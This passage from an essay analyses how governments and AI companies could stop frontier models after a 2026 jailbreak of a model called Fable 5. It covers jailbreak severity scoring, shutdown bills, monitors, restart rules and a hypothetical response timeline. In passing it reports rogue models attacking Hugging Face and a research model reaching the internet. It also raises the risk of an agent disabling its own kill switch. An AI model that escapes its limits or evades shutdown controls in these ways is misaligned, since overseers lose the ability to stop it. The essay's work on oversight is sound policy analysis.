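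Company policies have a different weakness, which Perez calls the self-judging trigger, because the company itself decides whether the policy's threshold has been met. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, commits it to halt development of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of danger until it has specified suitable safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, outside experts said the models responsible might already have reached that level (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*), but the decision was OpenAI's. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. It then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest in isolated environments. This was a reasonable precaution, but it fell short of the halt that a reader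 of the policy would have expected.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic argued in June over how serious the bypass was without any shared way of measuring it. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards against hacking. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are helping to develop it. Assessors score each jailbreak on four questions:

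1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
2. On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker find it?

The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

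The scores depend on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have scored highly, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

If the first answer is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. That rule would probably have decided the June case in Anthropic's favour, given its published comparisons with weaker models. But a jailbreak that people have tried only on easy tasks will score zero, whatever its potential. The draft would be more trustworthy if it required testers to try the technique on tasks that only the jailbroken model can do before anyone could award a zero.

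The scale also needs a steady supply of reports. Anthropic now invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and will let them publish once the timing is agreed, but most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but a government would still have to decide whether the model should stay online until they are in place.

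### Who may order a stop

Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Having one official in charge is an improvement on the June executive order, which, as Perez notes, divides AI security tasks among five officials without naming a lead. The problem is worse in South Korea, where any agency head may demand a shutdown but nobody is responsible for doing so.

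Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other federal proposals, none of them law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and officials could limit how fast capabilities grow; most measures would take eighteen months to start |
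| FRONTIER Act (as revised) | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would do so.

The MONITOR Act would move much of the argument over a model's safeguards to before its release, which is a better time because no customer depends on the model yet. If Anthropic had needed approval for Fable 5, officials would have had to accept or reject its safeguards before 9 June. But approval cannot replace a stop order, because testers will always miss something. Amazon, for example, found the Fable 5 bypass after the release.

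In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado objects to how Washington used its power in June, arguing that foreign buyers now see American AI as something Washington can cut off without warning and that companies may disclose fewer vulnerabilities if disclosure leads to a recall. Reduced disclosure is the more serious danger for safety, since officials learned of the bypass only because Amazon told them. Maldonado also points out that a shutdown order works fully only on models that a company runs on its own servers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government that stops a hosted model may therefore push users towards one that it cannot stop or repair.

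Supporters of the Kill Switch Act reply that control helps adoption. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. The comparison fits a developer's ability to stop its own system, which customers would presumably welcome, better than it fits a government order, because drivers decide for themselves when to brake. Maldonado does not oppose a shutdown power in principle, but wants Congress to write one that includes written notice, time to respond, graded remedies and an appeal.

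Inside a company, the usual difficulty is getting anyone to act in time. OpenAI's staff saw a warning on 27 June and let the hacking test continue. The company has since reversed the burden of proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within thirty minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

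That rule would probably have stopped the test in June, because the responders could not have shown that the alarm was false. But "expected to pause" is weaker than "must pause", and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within thirty minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour.

OpenAI later added a faster mechanism. Staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and the system stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic halt matters more than the 35-second limit because people take far longer than that to decide whether to stop a job. Like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, it has a trigger that a computer can check, and the company can easily undo the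 stop.

A fast stop command can also be misused. Perez warns that someone could impersonate an authorised official and shut down a system that hospitals or banks depend on. He wants both the checks on who is giving the order and the mechanism that carries it out to be independent of the AI agent, so that the agent can't judge the order or disable the switch.

### Evidence

Regulators get most of their information about a model from the company that wants to keep it running. Under the EU AI Act, a hospital or bank that sees a serious incident in a high-risk system must tell the provider first and the authorities afterwards. Perez proposes that it tell both at once, which would add no burden and would give the provider no time to prepare its explanation before the authorities hear of the incident. He would also give users of high-risk systems access to the provider's test records, and require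 the authorities to respond to credible evidence with a reasoned decision by a set date.

The EU has a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous general-purpose model but cannot demand access to the model themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Such evaluators could have told officials within hours how far the June bypass reached, but the arrangement depends on contracts that a company could decline to renew.

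Anthropic's draft bill would put outside evaluation into law. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator, like an auditor, might still hesitate to report a risk for fear of losing a client. The 72-hour limit is also long for an imminent risk. An evaluator who finds one should phone someone the same day and send the full report later.

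Regulators can also learn of dangers from employees. A staff member who saw alarms overruled might be the only person able to warn a regulator before an incident becomes public. California and Connecticut now forbid large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. New York's act has no such protection.

### How far a stop reaches

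Stopping an AI agent takes more than switching off one machine. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

- the model that generates the agent's decisions
- the connections through which it uses tools and other services
- the server running the agent's program
- the servers running the model
- the chips
- the power supply

Different firms often control the six places where an AI system can be stopped. Suppose the company behind the hospital agent stops its model at noon. Orders that the agent sent at 11.55 will still reach the supplier, and the agent's program may retry failed requests or switch to another model. A stop at any of the six places also can't cancel the bad orders, so someone has to do that separately.

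Under the Kill Switch Act, the largest developers would have to be able to stop a model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend an account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. These requirements are useful, but officials could not send an order to a cloud company, chip supplier or data centre unless it was also a covered developer.

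Perez would let an agency order cloud companies, model-hosting sites and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a specified activity when serious harm is imminent. This would help if the developer were unknown, as OpenAI was for four days in July, or refused to cooperate. It would also put other customers at risk, since one cloud company may serve thousands of them. An order should name the activity and leave the rest of the server running.

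The Kill Switch Act only partly addresses the harm that stopping an AI system can cause. The secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the standing rules. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the secretary could issue one without considering such disruption, including which hospitals would lose the system.

Maldonado would start with the remedy software companies already use for security flaws. The government would tell the developer about the problem in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If the repair failed, officials would restrict the dangerous feature or limit access to vetted users before considering a full shutdown. This suits a flaw that few people know about, but if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, they can continue during the repair period.

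### Duration, review and restart

The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for an order and no condition for a restart. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington for review, and the court would have no deadline for ruling. The same court took 206 days to rule on Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

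The maximum penalty for violating an emergency order is $20 million a day, so a company that refused to comply for thirty days would risk $600 million. Nearly every company would therefore obey the order before challenging it, and a slow review would then do it little good. A short expiry date would protect the company better than a right of appeal, because the secretary would have to give new reasons to renew the order, whether or not a court had reviewed the original ones.

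Perez found no law in force that settles who may approve a restart or on what evidence. He proposes that each order state its reasons and restart conditions, name the person who can certify that those conditions are met, and lapse after a short period unless officials show a fresh need.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best recent examples of a company managing a restart. In a two-week pause in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) identified this as the company's first pause over safety. Other research had already stopped after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI then examined each type of work separately and let it resume once it met the new security standard, starting with safety research. Its largest planned training run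 stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a pause should last until a company meets a safety standard rather than for a fixed period, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. She is right about a company's own pause, since a fixed period can end with the problem unsolved. A government order also needs a time limit, because otherwise an official could keep a product offline by never finding that the company has met the standard. An order can combine the standard and the time limit by lapsing on a set date unless the developer has failed the restart test.

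OpenAI also wants written safety arguments before any major reinforcement-learning run continues. The company describes these as an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and concedes that they cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, OpenAI both writes the standard and judges its own compliance. By contrast, the FAA set the conditions for the grounded 737 MAX's return to service and decided whether Boeing had met them.

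### 12 June 2026 under a preset procedure

To see what a complete procedure would change, suppose Congress had passed one in 2025 with these terms:

- **Trigger:** a technique gets past a public model's safeguards and gives users a dangerous ability that no widely available model offers.
- **Authority:** the commerce secretary decides, and no official may use export controls for the same purpose.
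- **Evidence:** CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has six hours to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The secretary may depart from its answer but must publish reasons.
- **Scope:** the order uses the least disruptive measure that CAISI expects to work.
- **Duration:** an order lasts three days after "cannot tell" and fourteen after "yes". Renewal needs a new finding from CAISI.
- **Review:** an independent official hears the developer within 24 hours and can suspend the order.
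- **Restart:** the order names a test, and CAISI must run it within a day of the developer's request.

Suppose also that the Commerce Department has Amazon's report by 9am on Friday. The test results below are invented.

| Eastern Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9am | Commerce sends the report to CAISI and Anthropic together, with a written notice. The six hours begin. |
| 10am | CAISI repeats Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and on weaker public models. It then tries the technique on twenty tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. |
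| 1pm | Anthropic replies in writing. It says what it disputes, what it can change that day and which customers a shutdown would endanger. |
| 3pm | CAISI answers "cannot tell". Weaker models match everything in Amazon's report, but two of the twenty hard tasks gave partial results. |
| 4pm | The secretary decides that Fable 5 must hand all cybersecurity requests to an older model for three days. |
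| 5pm | The order takes effect. Commerce publishes it with reasons and the restart test, leaving out the technique. |
| 8pm | CAISI checks whether the technique still works. If it does, Fable 5 goes offline for the rest of the three days. |
| Saturday, by 5pm | The independent official hears Anthropic. |
| Monday, 5pm | The order lapses unless CAISI has made a new finding. |

The 4pm measure is realistic because Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 8pm check is there in case the measure fails. The technique worked by making a forbidden request look harmless, and a wider filter could miss it too.

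Several of June's disputes would not have arisen. The notice would have recorded when Anthropic learned of the government's concern and whether officials wanted a repair or a withdrawal. Anthropic could not have complained that it had received only verbal evidence. Canadian accountants could have kept using Fable 5 for questions about depreciation, because the order would have applied to a type of request rather than to users of a particular nationality. Mythos 5 would have stayed online, because it already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about it.

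Officials would need to make a separate case, under other powers, to act on the suspicion that a China-linked group had access to Mythos. They might have good reasons to keep the evidence secret, so the public could still have only one anonymous source to go on. A judge could examine the evidence privately, but Anthropic would have trouble rebutting what it could not see.

CAISI might also say "cannot tell" nearly every time. Six hours is enough to repeat a few prompts on several models, but seldom enough to show that a technique will never unlock anything worse. The three-day order would then become the normal response to a credible report. That would be tolerable if such reports arrived once a year, but monthly reports would take some part of a model offline for about a tenth of the time. Rivals would also have an incentive to send reports.

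The procedure would not settle how much risk is too much either. An official who expects attackers to improve the technique might be alarmed by two partial results out of twenty, while an engineer who expects most attempts to fail might be reassured. The secretary could override a "no" from CAISI. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could still do it for a few days, but would have to sign a public explanation and defend it at a hearing the next day.

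If CAISI had answered "yes", users might have been without Fable 5 for almost as long as they were. Anthropic needed roughly two weeks to train and test the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, and a restart test based on that technique would have kept the model offline until the classifier was ready.
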